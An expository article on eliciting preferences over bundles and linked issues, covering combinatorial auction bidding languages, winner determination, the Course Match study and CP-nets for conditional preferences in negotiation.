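# Eliciting preferences over bundles and linked issues: bidding languages, CP-nets and query learning in auctions and automated negotiation

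## Why preferences over bundles are hard to state

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person, a firm or a program acting for either wants by asking selected questions instead of demanding a full statement. For a single item, one question ("what would you pay?") is enough. The task is harder when a deal has many parts and the value of each depends on the others, as when a telephone company bids for dozens of regional radio licences, or a manufacturer negotiates price, quantity, delivery time and warranty in one contract. The number of possible deals then grows so fast that nobody can attach a value to each. Economists and computer scientists have studied the problem mainly in auctions that sell many items together and in negotiations where software agents act for people.

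### Bundles and their values

A bundle is a set of items that a party may receive together, and a combinatorial auction lets people bid on bundles as well as on single items. Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg (2005), in *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions*, report uses in radio spectrum, truckload transport, bus routes and industrial procurement. People use these auctions because the items interact. A trucker's cost of serving one route depends on the loads carried on other routes, and a mobile operator may value licences for two neighbouring cities at more than the sum of their separate values, because its customers want to roam between them.

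Items are complements when a bundle is worth more than the sum of its parts, like a left shoe and a right shoe. They are substitutes when the bundle is worth less, like a theatre ticket and a football ticket for the same night (Endriss, 2008, *Combinatorial Auctions*).

A valuation is a function *v* that assigns each bundle its monetary value to one party, and a single valuation can contain both effects. Suppose a seller has three items, A, B and C. To the first bidder, A and B are worth 10 together and nothing separately, C is worth 6, and all three are worth 12. A and B are complements because they are worth more together than separately. The pair AB and the item C are substitutes because 12 is less than 10 + 6, so a bidder who already holds the pair gains only 2 from C. A second bidder will pay up to 7 for any bundle that contains A, and nothing for a bundle without it. A bidder who places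 the same value on every bundle containing one desired set, and zero on all others, is usually called "single-minded", as in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

This description doesn't specify what A and C, or B and C, are worth together to the first bidder. Most work on these auctions assumes free disposal, which means that extra items never lower a bundle's value, because the owner can throw them away. That is, *v*(S) ≤ *v*(T) whenever T contains everything in S. Under this assumption, A and C together are worth between 6 and 12. The example uses the lowest figure, 6, and does the same for B and C.

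Maniyar (2026), in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, uses the standard model in which utility is value minus payment, with free disposal and a value of zero for the empty bundle. If the first bidder buys A and B for 8, their utility is 2. Buying C for 3 gives a utility of 3, so at those prices the bidder does better with the less valuable bundle.

### How the numbers grow

Each item is either in a bundle or out of it, so *m* items give 2^*m* bundles. The empty bundle needs no value, so a full statement of preferences takes 7 values for three items, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. A bidder who spent ten seconds on each value would need about four months of nonstop work to cover twenty items. Valuing a bundle can also take much longer than ten seconds. For example, an airline that wants landing slots may have to rework its timetable to put a price on one combination.

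Cramton and colleagues point out that 2^*m* values are enough only if bidders care only about the items they receive themselves. A bidder who also cares which rivals get the other items would have to value all *n*^*m* ways of dividing *m* items among *n* bidders.

Recent auction designs based on neural networks have the same problem. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) describes listing all bundles as generally impractical and recommends its method for problems with a moderate number of valid bundles, such as spectrum packages, where practical rules already exclude most combinations.

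Still, 2^*m* is the worst case. The second bidder's valuation can be written as "A, 7" however many items the seller adds, and the first bidder's takes three bundle-price pairs. Bidding languages, which are rules for writing a valuation as a combination of simple bids, make use of such short descriptions. But a valuation without any pattern has no short description, and an auctioneer does not know in advance which kind a bidder has.

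Selling the items one at a time would avoid bundle bids, but it passes the difficulty to the bidders. Endriss observes that the best bid in one sale may depend on which later sales the bidder can expect to win. Suppose the seller auctions A, then B, then C. The first bidder can win A by bidding just above 7, take B and C unopposed, and finish with a utility of about 12 − 7 = 5. Letting A go and getting C for nothing is better, with a utility of 6. But if a third bidder will pay 4 for C, letting A go gives only 6 − 4 = 2, whereas winning A and B for 7 gives 3. The first bidder's best bid for A therefore depends on the competition for C, which has not yet been auctioned.

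### Choosing who gets what

With bundle bids in hand, the auctioneer has to find the allocation with the highest total. This task is winner determination. Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm, in *The Winner Determination Problem*, define it as choosing at most one bundle for each bidder so that no item goes to two bidders and the sum of the bids on the chosen bundles is as large as possible. The auctioneer may keep some items. In the example, if both bidders state their true values and the seller keeps nothing, there are eight possibilities:

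| First bidder gets | Value | Second bidder gets | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | nothing | 0 | 12 |
| A, B | 10 | C | 0 | 10 |
| A, C | 6 | B | 0 | 6 |
| B, C | 6 | A | 7 | **13** |
| A | 0 | B, C | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | A, C | 7 | 7 |
| C | 6 | A, B | 7 | **13** |
| nothing | 0 | A, B, C | 7 | 7 |

The second bidder should get A and the first should get C, for a total of 13. It doesn't matter who gets B, because B is worth nothing once the pair is split. An auctioneer who accepted the largest bid, 12 for everything, would miss the best allocation.

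Efficiency measures how much value such a mistake loses. It is the total value of the chosen allocation divided by the highest total possible. Giving everything to the first bidder has an efficiency of 12/13, or about 92%. Giving that bidder A and B, and the second bidder C, has an efficiency of 10/13, or about 77%. Payments don't enter the calculation. Maniyar describes one area of the 2016–17 US Broadcast Incentive Auction in which T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular together bid $12.2 million for the frequency blocks they won, and paid nothing. The blocks still went to the bidders who valued them most.

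With three items, a table is enough. With *k* bids there are 2^*k* sets of bids, and Lehmann and colleagues consider checking them all feasible only below about 30 bids. Cleverer algorithms help, but the problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case in time polynomial in the length of the bids would lead to polynomial-time methods for a huge class of other problems. Computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists. The problem stays NP-hard even when every bidder submits one bid, every bid has a price of 1 and every item appears in exactly two bids. In practice, however, good search algorithms often solve even large auctions, according to Endriss.

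Computing the best allocation and stating preferences are separate obstacles. Lehmann and colleagues note that if every bidder supplied a complete table of 2^*m* values, dynamic programming, a standard technique, would find the best allocation in time polynomial in the size of the tables. But nobody can fill in such tables.

The auctioneer rarely needs all of the bidders' values. The two bidders in the example have seven values each, and five of the fourteen are enough to prove that 13 is the best total. These are the first bidder's values for all three items (12) and for B and C (6), and the second bidder's values for all three items (7), for A alone (7), and for B and C (0). By free disposal, if the first bidder receives A, that bidder's bundle is worth at most 12 and whatever remains for the second is worth 0. If the first bidder does not receive A, the two bundles are worth at most 6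 and 7, so no allocation can beat 13. The proof doesn't use the first bidder's value of 10 for A and B, although it looks like the most important fact about that bidder. However, an auctioneer who starts out knowing none of the values has to discover which five to ask for.

### From items to issues

An issue in a negotiation is a point the parties have to agree on, such as delivery time, and it has a finite set of options. An outcome is a complete deal, with one option chosen for every issue, and *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) writes it as a list of those options. A negotiation may cover price alone, or it may cover hundreds of issues related to quality, timing, penalties and conditions (Jennings, Parsons and colleagues, *Automated Negotiation*).

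As with bundles, *n* issues with two options each give 2^*n* outcomes. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, report that 50 such issues have about 10^15 outcomes and 100 have 1.27 × 10^30. The number grows even faster when each issue has more options. Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues, in *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*, describe a 2014 competition between negotiating programs in which every issue had ten options. The smallest cases had ten issues and 10 billion outcomes, and the largest had 50 issues and 10^50 outcomes. The programs could look up their own utility for one deal at a time, and each negotiation lasted three minutes. A program that checked a million deals a second would have covered less than 2% of the outcomes in the smallest cases. Even a party with a definite utility function may therefore not know which deals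 it likes best.

A bundle is simply an outcome over yes/no issues. "Does the first bidder get A?" is one issue, and the same question about B and C gives two more. Robu and Klein read their model this way: the yes/no issues describe which items change hands, and a separate sum of money is the price. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the three answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the first bidder's valuation becomes

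*v* = 10*ab* + 6*c* − 4*abc*.

Setting all three variables to 1 gives 10 + 6 − 4 = 12, as it should. Three coefficients replace a table of eight values. A method that learns such coefficients from answers works as readily on a contract with yes/no clauses as on an auction, which is why the two fields share techniques.

In much of the early work on automated negotiation, each issue has its own weight and the utility of a deal is the weighted sum. A hundred yes/no issues then need only a hundred numbers. Adding a term for every pair of issues raises the count to 5,050, still far fewer than the roughly 10^30 possible deals. The weighted sum fails when issues are linked, that is, when the preferred option on one depends on the option chosen for another. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains*, mention diners who want white wine if the main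 course is fish and red otherwise. CP-nets are a graphical notation for conditional preferences of this kind.

Asking about linked issues separately can produce the outcome that most people rank last, as Chevaleyre and colleagues show with a vote. Five residents must decide whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. Two want only the pool, two want only the court, and all four think building both is the worst possible result. The fifth wants both. In a separate vote on the pool, the two who want only the pool vote yes, hoping the court will fail, and so does the fifth resident. The pool wins 3–2, and the court wins 3–2 in the same way, so the town builds both. Asking residents to rank whole outcomes would avoid this, but just ten yes/no issues produce 1,024 outcomes to rank.

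### Auctions and negotiations

In an auction, a centre questions many bidders, and money changes hands. In a negotiation, two or more agents exchange offers, often without a centre, and money may be one of several issues or absent. The distinction is not sharp. Jennings and colleagues treat an auction as one kind of negotiation protocol. A negotiation also looks much like an auction when it has a mediator, a neutral third party that gathers information from all sides and proposes deals.

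Which deals are Pareto-efficient depends on whether the parties can freely pay each other. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. Suppose the first bidder already owns A, B and C, which it values at 12 together, and the second owns nothing. Without money this allocation is Pareto-efficient, because the second bidder gains only by getting A, and losing A would cut the first bidder's value from 12 to 6. If the second bidder can pay, the allocation is no longer Pareto-efficient, because the first can sell A at any price between 6 and 7 and both gain. When payments are possible, every allocation with less than the highest total value leaves room for such a trade, so the Pareto-efficient allocations are the ones that maximise total value, which is the auctioneer's aim. Without payments there may be many Pareto-efficient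 deals, and the parties still have to choose among them.

In automated negotiation, the parties usually take turns making offers. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players dividing a pie, where one proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it and continues bargaining. Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues (2017), in *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, describe the version that software agents use. One party makes an offer, and the other accepts, makes a counter-offer or walks away. When there are more than two parties, they take turns in a fixed order and reach a deal only if everyone else accepts the latest offer.

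In Rubinstein's bargaining model, two players divide a single pie, so each knows that the other wants a larger share. When they negotiate over many issues, neither can be sure which changes the other wants. Jennings and colleagues point out that a proposer can't learn from a bare rejection what was wrong with the offer or how close the two sides are. A counter-offer provides more information, but the recipient has to infer the preferences behind it.

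### Who asks whom

Questions about preferences can run along three lines, which differ in what the person answering has to lose.

An auctioneer or mediator can ask the parties directly how much they value a bundle, which bundle they would choose at given prices, or which of two outcomes they prefer. The auctioneer or mediator can also use one party's answers to decide what to ask another, as the five-question proof suggests. But the answers help determine who gets what and at what price, so a party may have a reason to distort them.

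An agent can also try to learn its counterpart's preferences. It usually has no agreed questionnaire to work from, only offers, rejections and whatever the counterpart chooses to say. The counterpart may prefer to reveal little, because an agent that knows the least the counterpart would accept can offer exactly that.

Finally, an agent has to question its own user. The user has every reason to answer honestly, because the agent bargains on their behalf, but may lack the patience or not know the answer. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, warn of "elicitation fatigue" and add that people often struggle to put their preferences into words. Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, therefore penalize each request for information and let the agent decide how much more to ask at every stage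 of the bargaining.

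## Bidding languages for bundles

The simplest bid on a bundle, called an atomic bid, names one bundle S and one price *p*. It gives a bundle T the value *p* if T contains everything in S, and 0 otherwise. The second bidder in the example, who will pay 7 for any bundle that contains A, needs only the atomic bid (A, 7). The first bidder, who values A and B at 10 together, C at 6 and all three at 12, has to combine several atomic bids. Nisan compared the main languages for combining them in *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions*, examining which valuations a bidder can express in each and how many atomic bids that takes.

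### OR and XOR

With an OR bid, the bidder offers to take any number of the atomic bids together and pay the sum of their prices, as long as no item appears in two of them. The value of a bundle is

*v*(T) = the largest total price of non-overlapping atomic bids whose bundles lie inside T.

The first bidder might try (AB, 10) OR (C, 6). This gives the right value for every bundle except the full set, which gets 10 + 6 = 16 instead of 12. No other OR bid works either. The atomic bids that make AB worth 10 can't overlap with those that make C worth 6, so a bundle with all three items is always worth at least 16. OR bids can express only valuations without substitutes.

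With an XOR bid, the auctioneer may accept at most one of the atomic bids, so

*v*(T) = the highest price of any atomic bid whose bundle lies inside T.

The first bidder's valuation becomes (AB, 10) XOR (C, 6) XOR (ABC, 12). Any valuation can be written as an XOR bid, because the bidder can list every bundle if necessary. This can be necessary even when preferences are very simple. Suppose a bidder values each of *m* items at 1, whatever else they get. An OR bid takes *m* atomic bids, while an XOR bid takes 2^*m* − 1, because only one atomic bid counts and every bundle is worth more than the smaller bundles inside it. With twenty items, the OR bid takes 20 atomic bids and the XOR bid takes more than a million. Governments have used XOR bids in spectrum auctions, but Goetzendorff, Bichler and colleagues (2014) consider the lists too long to be practical in large markets.

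### Mixing the two

An OR-of-XOR bid joins several XOR bids, called clauses, with OR. The bidder takes at most one atomic bid from each clause and pays the total. If *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ are the valuations that the clauses describe, then

*v*(T) = the largest sum *v*₁(T₁) + … + *v*ₖ(Tₖ) over all ways of dividing T into separate parts T₁, …, Tₖ.

An XOR-of-OR bid reverses this structure, so each clause is an OR bid. The bidder accepts only one clause, so *v*(T) is the largest of *v*₁(T), …, *v*ₖ(T).

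OR* keeps plain OR but adds dummy items, which are worthless tokens that only one bidder can bid on. Two atomic bids that contain the same dummy can't both win. The value of T is therefore the OR value of T plus all of the bidder's dummies. With a dummy item *d*, the first bidder has these options:

| Language | The first bidder's valuation |
|---|---|
| XOR | (AB, 10) XOR (C, 6) XOR (ABC, 12) |
| OR-of-XOR | [(AB, 10) XOR (C, 6)] OR (C, 2) |
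| XOR-of-OR | [(AB, 10) OR (C, 2)] XOR (C, 6) |
| OR* | (AB*d*, 10) OR (C*d*, 6) OR (C, 2) |

The last three rely on C being worth 6 alone but adding only 2 to the pair. Each of the four languages needs at least three atomic bids, because the values 10 and 6 require one each, and those two bids can make the full set worth only 10 or 16.

With more items, the languages differ enormously in length. The table gives the number of atomic bids for four valuations that Nisan analysed:

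| What the bidder wants from *m* items | XOR | OR-of-XOR | XOR-of-OR | OR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item, at 1 each | 2^*m* − 1 | *m* | *m* | *m* |
| Items of one colour, at 1 each (half are red, half blue) | 2^(*m*/2 + 1) − 2 | 2^(*m*/2 + 1) − 2 | *m* | *m* |
| Up to *K* items, at 1 each | one per bundle of up to *K* items | *Km* | at least 2^(*m*^(1/4)), if *K* = √*m*/2 | *Km* |
| Any half of the items, for 1 in total | *m* choose *m*/2 | *m* choose *m*/2 | *m* choose *m*/2 | *m* choose *m*/2 |

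A bidder who wants items of only one colour can write an XOR-of-OR bid with one clause for the red items and one for the blue. In an OR-of-XOR bid, a red atomic bid and a blue one in different clauses could both win, and the bidder would pay for both colours. All the atomic bids must therefore go into one clause, as an XOR list of every single-colour bundle. With 20 items of each colour, this list has about two million entries, while the XOR-of-OR bid needs only 40 atomic bids.

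The advantage is reversed for a bidder who wants up to *K* items. An OR-of-XOR bid needs *K* clauses, each offering 1 for any single item. The same method works whenever items are interchangeable and each further one adds no more value than the last. An XOR-of-OR bid is harder to write because prices within an OR clause add up. If a clause reaches the value *K* for one set of items by adding many small bids, it can reach *K* for a second set only if that set overlaps every one of those bids. Otherwise some larger bundle would be worth more than *K*. Few sets meet this condition, so the bidder needs either a great many clauses or very long ones. However, the proof matters only for enormous auctions. For 10,000 items, it shows only that an XOR-of-OR bid needs at least 2^10 = 1,024 atomic bids, while the OR-of-XOR version takes 500,000.

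OR* is at least as brief as any of these. Nisan proved that a bidder can turn any combination of ORs and XORs with *s* atomic bids, however deeply nested, into an OR* bid with *s* atomic bids and at most *s*² dummies. The OR* bid needs only one dummy for each pair of atomic bids that must not win together.

But OR* doesn't help a bidder who will pay 1 for any half of the items and nothing for fewer. No atomic bid on a smaller bundle can carry a positive price, so the bidder must list every bundle of exactly half the items. There are 184,756 such bundles for twenty items, although one sentence is enough to describe the valuation.

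### Prices on parts of a formula

The languages so far put prices on bundles and then combine the bids. Boutilier and Hoos, in *Bidding Languages for Combinatorial Auctions*, instead let bidders write a logical formula about the items and attach a price to any part of it. The bidder pays the sum of the prices on all the parts that come true. The exception is their version of XOR, in which only the more valuable side counts. The first bidder's valuation becomes

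⟨⟨A ∧ B, 6⟩ ∨ ⟨C, 2⟩, 4⟩,

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The pair makes the left part and the whole formula true, for 6 + 4 = 10. C alone gives 2 + 4 = 6, and all three items give 6 + 2 + 4 = 12.

This saves little with three items, but much more when one item is useful in combination with many others. Boutilier and Hoos describe a bidder who wants a machine M and four raw materials to process on it, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. The materials are worthless without the machine. The logical bid has one part per material:

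⟨M ∧ R₁, 1⟩ ∨ ⟨M ∧ R₂, 2⟩ ∨ ⟨M ∧ R₃, 3⟩ ∨ ⟨M ∧ R₄, 4⟩.

In OR*, every atomic bid with a positive price has to include the machine, so only one can win, and the bidder needs a separate atomic bid for each of the 15 sets of materials. With twenty materials, the logical bid has 20 parts and the OR* bid has more than a million. The logical bid is shorter because a single item can make several parts of the formula true at once.

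### Trees for buying and selling

In a combinatorial exchange, participants can buy and sell in the same deal. For example, an airline may want evening landing slots only if it can sell a morning slot to help pay for them. *TBBL* (Cavallo, Parkes and colleagues, 2005) presents a tree-based bidding language for such cases, and *ICE* (Lubin, Juda and colleagues, 2008) describes an exchange built around it.

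Each leaf of the tree is an item to buy or sell, and each branching point sets the minimum and maximum number of its branches that the deal must satisfy. "All of them" is AND, "exactly one" is XOR, and "at least one" is OR. A branch counts only if the node above it is satisfied. Any node can carry a positive or negative value, and a trade is worth the largest total value that any allowed choice of satisfied nodes gives.

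In Lubin and colleagues' example, an airline wants to buy two or three of the evening slots at 4pm, 6pm and 8pm, which it values at $1, $4 and $3. It will sell exactly one of its morning slots at 5am, 7am and 9am, and giving one up would cost it $2, $9 or $5 respectively. Buying the 6pm and 8pm slots and selling the 5am slot is worth 4 + 3 − 2 = $5. The tree representing this bid has nine nodes and covers 12 swaps. With ten evening and ten morning slots, a tree of 23 nodes would cover 1,650 swaps.

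The "any half of the items" valuation also becomes short. For twenty items, the bidder draws one node worth 1, places the twenty items below it, and requires at least ten of them. The tree has 21 nodes, while OR* needs 184,756 atomic bids.

Cavallo and colleagues report that for some realistic preferences their trees are exponentially shorter than both OR* and Boutilier and Hoos's formulas. But the machine-and-materials bid is easier to write as a formula, because one purchased machine can't satisfy several leaves of a tree. Lubin and colleagues chose this rule so that a bidder can understand the value of one part of a tree without reading the rest.

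Bidders can give a lower and an upper bound at each node instead of an exact value, and narrow the bounds as the exchange announces prices. In simulations with 100 items of 20 types and eight truthful bidders, whose trees averaged 112 nodes, the exchange finished in an average of seven rounds. Bidders could leave more than 60% of their maximum attainable value unspecified when the best trade became known.

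### What winner determination costs

Winner determination is NP-hard in all the languages that combine bids or items, but the structure of the bids affects how hard it is in practice. With OR* bids, winner determination is an integer program that has one yes-or-no decision for each atomic bid and treats dummy items like real ones. Good commercial software exists for such programs. Lahaie (2007), in *A Modular Framework for Multi-Agent Preference Elicitation*, notes that OR and XOR bids translate into them just as directly.

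The problem is easy to solve if the auctioneer can accept fractions of bids, but the answer may be useless if the items are indivisible. Nisan showed that this easier version gives a valid allocation exactly when each item, including the dummies, can be priced so that every winning bid is at least the total price of its items and every losing bid is at most the total price of its items. In the example, the prices are 7 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C and 4 for the dummy *d*, which add up to 13, the value of the best allocation. Such prices always exist if bidders submit only OR-of-XOR bids on single items, but then bidders cannot express complements.

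Even computing a bundle's value from a bid can be hard. With an XOR bid, the auctioneer scans the list for the highest applicable price, but with an OR bid, the auctioneer has to find the highest-valued set of non-overlapping atomic bids. This problem is NP-complete and equivalent to choosing the winning bids in an auction where each atomic bid belongs to a different bidder. Nisan doesn't see this as a serious objection, because the auctioneer has to solve such problems anyway and can justify the result by showing the bidder which atomic bids were accepted.

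Shorter bids can also make the search faster. In *Solving Concisely Expressed Combinatorial Auction Problems*, Boutilier turned logical bids directly into integer programs whose size grows in proportion to the length of the formulas. Five random auctions with 20 items and 40 bids took 0.14 seconds to solve on average. When Boutilier first expanded each formula into the equivalent list of bundles, up to 65,535 per bid, the average rose to 221.9 seconds. For very small formulas, with at most 15 bundles each, the lists were faster, at 0.02 seconds against 0.06. The bids were randomly generated, so the results are weak evidence of how much time real bidders' formulas would save. Lubin and colleagues encode their trees similarly, and the size of their program depends on the number of nodes rather than the number of possible trades.

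### What people do with a bidding language

A short bid is useful only if people can write it correctly. *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) tested whether MBA students at the Wharton School could do this, using a course-assignment system that the school later adopted as Course Match. Students receive nearly equal budgets of artificial money, and a computer looks for prices at which demand roughly matches the available seats. It then buys each student the best schedule they can afford, so it needs each student's ranking of all possible schedules.

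Students provide that ranking by giving each course a value from 1 to 100. Courses left blank count as 0. Students can also enter adjustments, which are bonuses or penalties for taking two particular courses together. The value of a schedule is the sum of its course values and adjustments.

This language can't express the A-B-C valuation. Pairwise adjustments can make A and B worth 10 together and C worth 6, but reducing the full set from 16 to 12 would require an adjustment for all three items together. The error would do no harm here, because Course Match uses only the ranking and the full set comes first either way. Other simple preferences are tedious to express. A student who wants at most one of six courses has to enter 15 penalties, one for each pair.

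Budish and Kessler ran eight laboratory sessions with 132 students in late 2011. Students had ten minutes to report their preferences over 25 real course sections, which could form about 50,000 schedules. They could check a list of the ten schedules that ranked highest based on their reports. The researchers then showed each student up to 19 pairs of schedules, asked which schedule in each pair they preferred, and treated these choices as the student's true preferences.

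Students entered an average of 1.08 adjustments, out of 300 possible pairs, and at least half entered none. Their reports agreed with 84% of the 1,661 direct choices, and with 92% of those in which the student strongly preferred one schedule. About three-quarters of students had at least one contradiction, but large ones were rare.

Some of these contradictions may reflect careless choices rather than bad reports. Students whose schedules differed under the new system and the school's existing points auction had to choose between the two schedules twice, at the beginning and the end. Of these 115 students, 17 didn't give a consistent answer. The students also had nothing at stake, so they may have taken less care than in a real course assignment.

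Students had particular trouble putting exact numbers on their preferences. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more likely when those numbers determined which schedule the system put first than when the student's ranking of the courses was enough to determine it. Adjustments did not make contradictions significantly more common, but they affected only 87 of the comparisons. Students also had no way to report some preferences, such as wanting at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday.

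The errors reduced the new system's benefit to students. In the direct choices, 56 students preferred their schedule from the new system and 42 preferred the one from the points auction, a difference that was only marginally significant. Based on the preferences students had reported, the split should have been 79 to 35. Wharton nevertheless adopted the system in 2013, and the share of students satisfied with their schedules rose from 45% in the last year of the auction to 64% in the first year of Course Match.

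Wharton kept the same language. The committee in charge had considered adjustments for sets of any size, which would have let students express every possible ranking, but judged them too complicated. Instead, the school trained students to think about how much more they valued one course than another, and let them inspect more of the resulting ranking. Lahaie cites reports that businesses also find it more convenient to state volume discounts and side constraints, such as limits on the deals they will accept, than to submit long lists of bundle bids.

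A language can also be too powerful for the auctioneer to handle. Nisan considers letting each bidder submit a computer program that calculates the value of any bundle. Bidders could then express every reasonable valuation concisely, but Nisan sees no hope of an algorithm that could find a reasonable allocation from such bids. A language with very few features is easy to learn and process, but Budish and Kessler point out that it may make bidding harder, because people have to work out how to fit their real preferences into it.

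## CP-nets for conditional preferences

Every bid in a bidding language needs a number, but the students in Budish and Kessler's experiment ranked courses more reliably than they put numbers on them. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a graph that records preferences without numbers. For each issue, it shows which option a person prefers, given the options chosen on the issues that preference depends on. The standard account is *CP-nets* by Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004).

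### Graph, tables and "all else equal"

A CP-net has one node for each issue. An arrow runs from issue Y to issue X, making Y a parent of X, if the person's preference on X depends on the option chosen for Y. Each issue also has a conditional preference table, which lists the person's ranking of that issue's options for each combination of options on its parents.

Suppose a row of X's table ranks option *x* above *x*′ when the parents have the options *u*. A ranking ≻ of whole outcomes satisfies this row if

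*u x y* ≻ *u x*′ *y* for every combination *y* of options on the remaining issues.

Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this "all else equal" reading with a remark by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one.

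A ranking satisfies the net if it satisfies every row of every table, and several rankings may do so. One outcome dominates another if it is higher in every ranking that satisfies the net. If it is higher in some of these rankings and lower in others, the two outcomes are incomparable. Incomparability is different from indifference, because the person may have a firm preference between the two outcomes that doesn't follow from the tables.

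### A supply contract

A buyer negotiates a contract with three issues and has these preferences:

| Issue | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | none | fast ≻ slow |
| Payment | delivery | given fast delivery, later ≻ upfront; given slow delivery, upfront ≻ later |
| Warranty | payment | given later payment, warranty ≻ none; given upfront payment, none ≻ warranty |

The graph is a chain, delivery → payment → warranty. Boutilier and colleagues use a net of the same shape for a dinner, where the choice of soup depends on the main course and the choice of wine depends on the soup.

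There are eight outcomes and twelve swaps, or pairs of outcomes that differ in one issue only. The tables decide every swap. Start with fast delivery, later payment and a warranty. Dropping the warranty makes this contract worse, because the buyer wants one when paying later. Moving the payment upfront then makes it worse again. From (fast, upfront, no warranty) there are two ways down. Adding a warranty gives (fast, upfront, warranty), and slowing the delivery gives (slow, upfront, no warranty). Making the other of these two changes leads from either contract to (slow, upfront, warranty). Postponing the payment is the next step down, and dropping the warranty is the last. This uses eight of the swaps, and the other four agree with the result:

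| Place | Delivery | Payment | Warranty | Preferences it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast | later | yes | none |
| 2 | fast | later | no | warranty |
| 3 | fast | upfront | no | payment |
| 4 or 5 | fast | upfront | yes | payment, warranty |
| 4 or 5 | slow | upfront | no | delivery |
| 6 | slow | upfront | yes | delivery, warranty |
| 7 | slow | later | yes | delivery, payment |
| 8 | slow | later | no | all three |

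Eight outcomes form 28 pairs. The tables settle twelve of them directly, and another fifteen follow from sequences of swaps. The remaining pair, (fast, upfront, warranty) and (slow, upfront, no warranty), is incomparable. The last column shows why. Under the "all else equal" reading, violating the preference on a parent is worse than violating the preference on its child, although the buyer never said so. But the net does not determine whether one violation at the top of the chain is worse than two further down.

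Five statements thus determine nearly all of the 28 comparisons. Each statement is also the answer to a question about a single swap, so a CP-net can be learned by asking such questions. The reduction grows quickly with the number of issues. A chain of 20 two-option issues needs 39 statements, while its outcomes form about 550 billion pairs.

The saving depends on each issue having few parents, because each two-option parent doubles the size of the table. An issue with ten such parents needs 1,024 rows, even if the rule is simple. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) gives the example of a person who prefers "yes" on one issue if all the others are "yes", and "no" otherwise. With ten other issues, eleven conditional statements can replace the 1,024 rows.

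### Finding the best outcome

A net is acyclic if no path of arrows leads back to where it started. An acyclic net with complete tables and no ties has exactly one best outcome, and Boutilier and colleagues find it with a "forward sweep":

1. List the issues so that parents come before their children.
2. Fix any options that are not open to choice.
3. Go down the list and give each remaining issue its preferred option, given the options on its parents.

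For the supply contract, the sweep picks fast delivery, then later payment, then a warranty. If the supplier can only deliver slowly, the sweep picks upfront payment and no warranty. The sweep takes time proportional to the number of issues.

This works because any outcome with the fixed options can be turned into the same final outcome by going down the list and changing one issue at a time to its preferred option. Each change either improves the outcome or leaves it as it was, so the final outcome dominates all the others with the fixed options.

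Researchers at Ben-Gurion University used the sweep to lay out medical records on a screen. A doctor describes in a CP-net how to display each scan, graph and note, depending on what else is visible. If a reader zooms in on one part of a CT image, the program keeps that choice fixed and runs the sweep again. In Boutilier and colleagues' example, the X-ray then appears in its plain form and the notes as a summary.

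The sweep can't handle a supplier who rules out combinations of options rather than single options. If the supplier offers only the two contracts that tie for fourth place, the buyer has to compare them as whole contracts, and the buyer's agent needs a further rule for handling incomparable offers.

### Testing dominance

An improving swap changes one issue to a better option, given the current options for its parents. Boutilier and colleagues proved that in an acyclic net, outcome A dominates outcome B exactly when a sequence of improving swaps leads from B to A. Testing dominance therefore means searching for such a sequence.

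For instance, (fast, upfront, no warranty) dominates (slow, later, no warranty). Moving the payment upfront is an improvement while delivery is slow, and speeding up the delivery is then another. The order matters because a search that speeds up the delivery first reaches (fast, later, no warranty), which is better than the target (fast, upfront, no warranty), and improving swaps cannot lead from there to a worse outcome.

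The incomparable pair fails the test in both directions. Starting from (fast, upfront, warranty), the search would have to change fast delivery to slow, which is never an improvement. Starting from (slow, upfront, no warranty), the only improving swap is to fast delivery, which gives a contract already better than the target.

When every issue has two options and at most one parent, a simple rule lets the algorithm search without backtracking. It drops issues at the bottom of the graph that already have their target option. Among the rest, it changes an issue that it can improve and that has no improvable issue below it. This takes at most about *n*² steps for *n* issues. The sequence can still be long, because an issue may have to change back and forth to allow changes further down. Boutilier and colleagues construct a chain in which two outcomes differ in 11 of 21 issues, yet the shortest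 sequence between them has 121 swaps. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) cites a later result that dominance in trees can be tested in linear time, which is possible only if the algorithm doesn't write out the whole sequence.

Other graphs can be much harder. The table assumes two options per issue:

| Graph | Complexity of testing dominance |
|---|---|
| Tree (at most one parent per issue) | polynomial |
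| Polytree (no loops even if arrows could be followed backwards), with a limit on the number of parents | polynomial |
| Acyclic, with at most one directed path between any two issues | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic graph | NP-hard |
| Any graph, including cyclic ones | PSPACE-complete |

Boutilier and colleagues proved the NP-completeness result by encoding the satisfiability problem as a CP-net. This problem asks whether a set of variables can be assigned "true" or "false" so that every clause in a given set is true. Each variable becomes a pair of issues that start at "no" and can each change once to "yes". The issue that changes first determines whether the variable is true or false. Each clause becomes an issue that can improve only while, for some variable that makes the clause true, the first issue in the pair has changed and the other has not. A sequence that improves every issue therefore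 exists only if all the clauses can be made true together.

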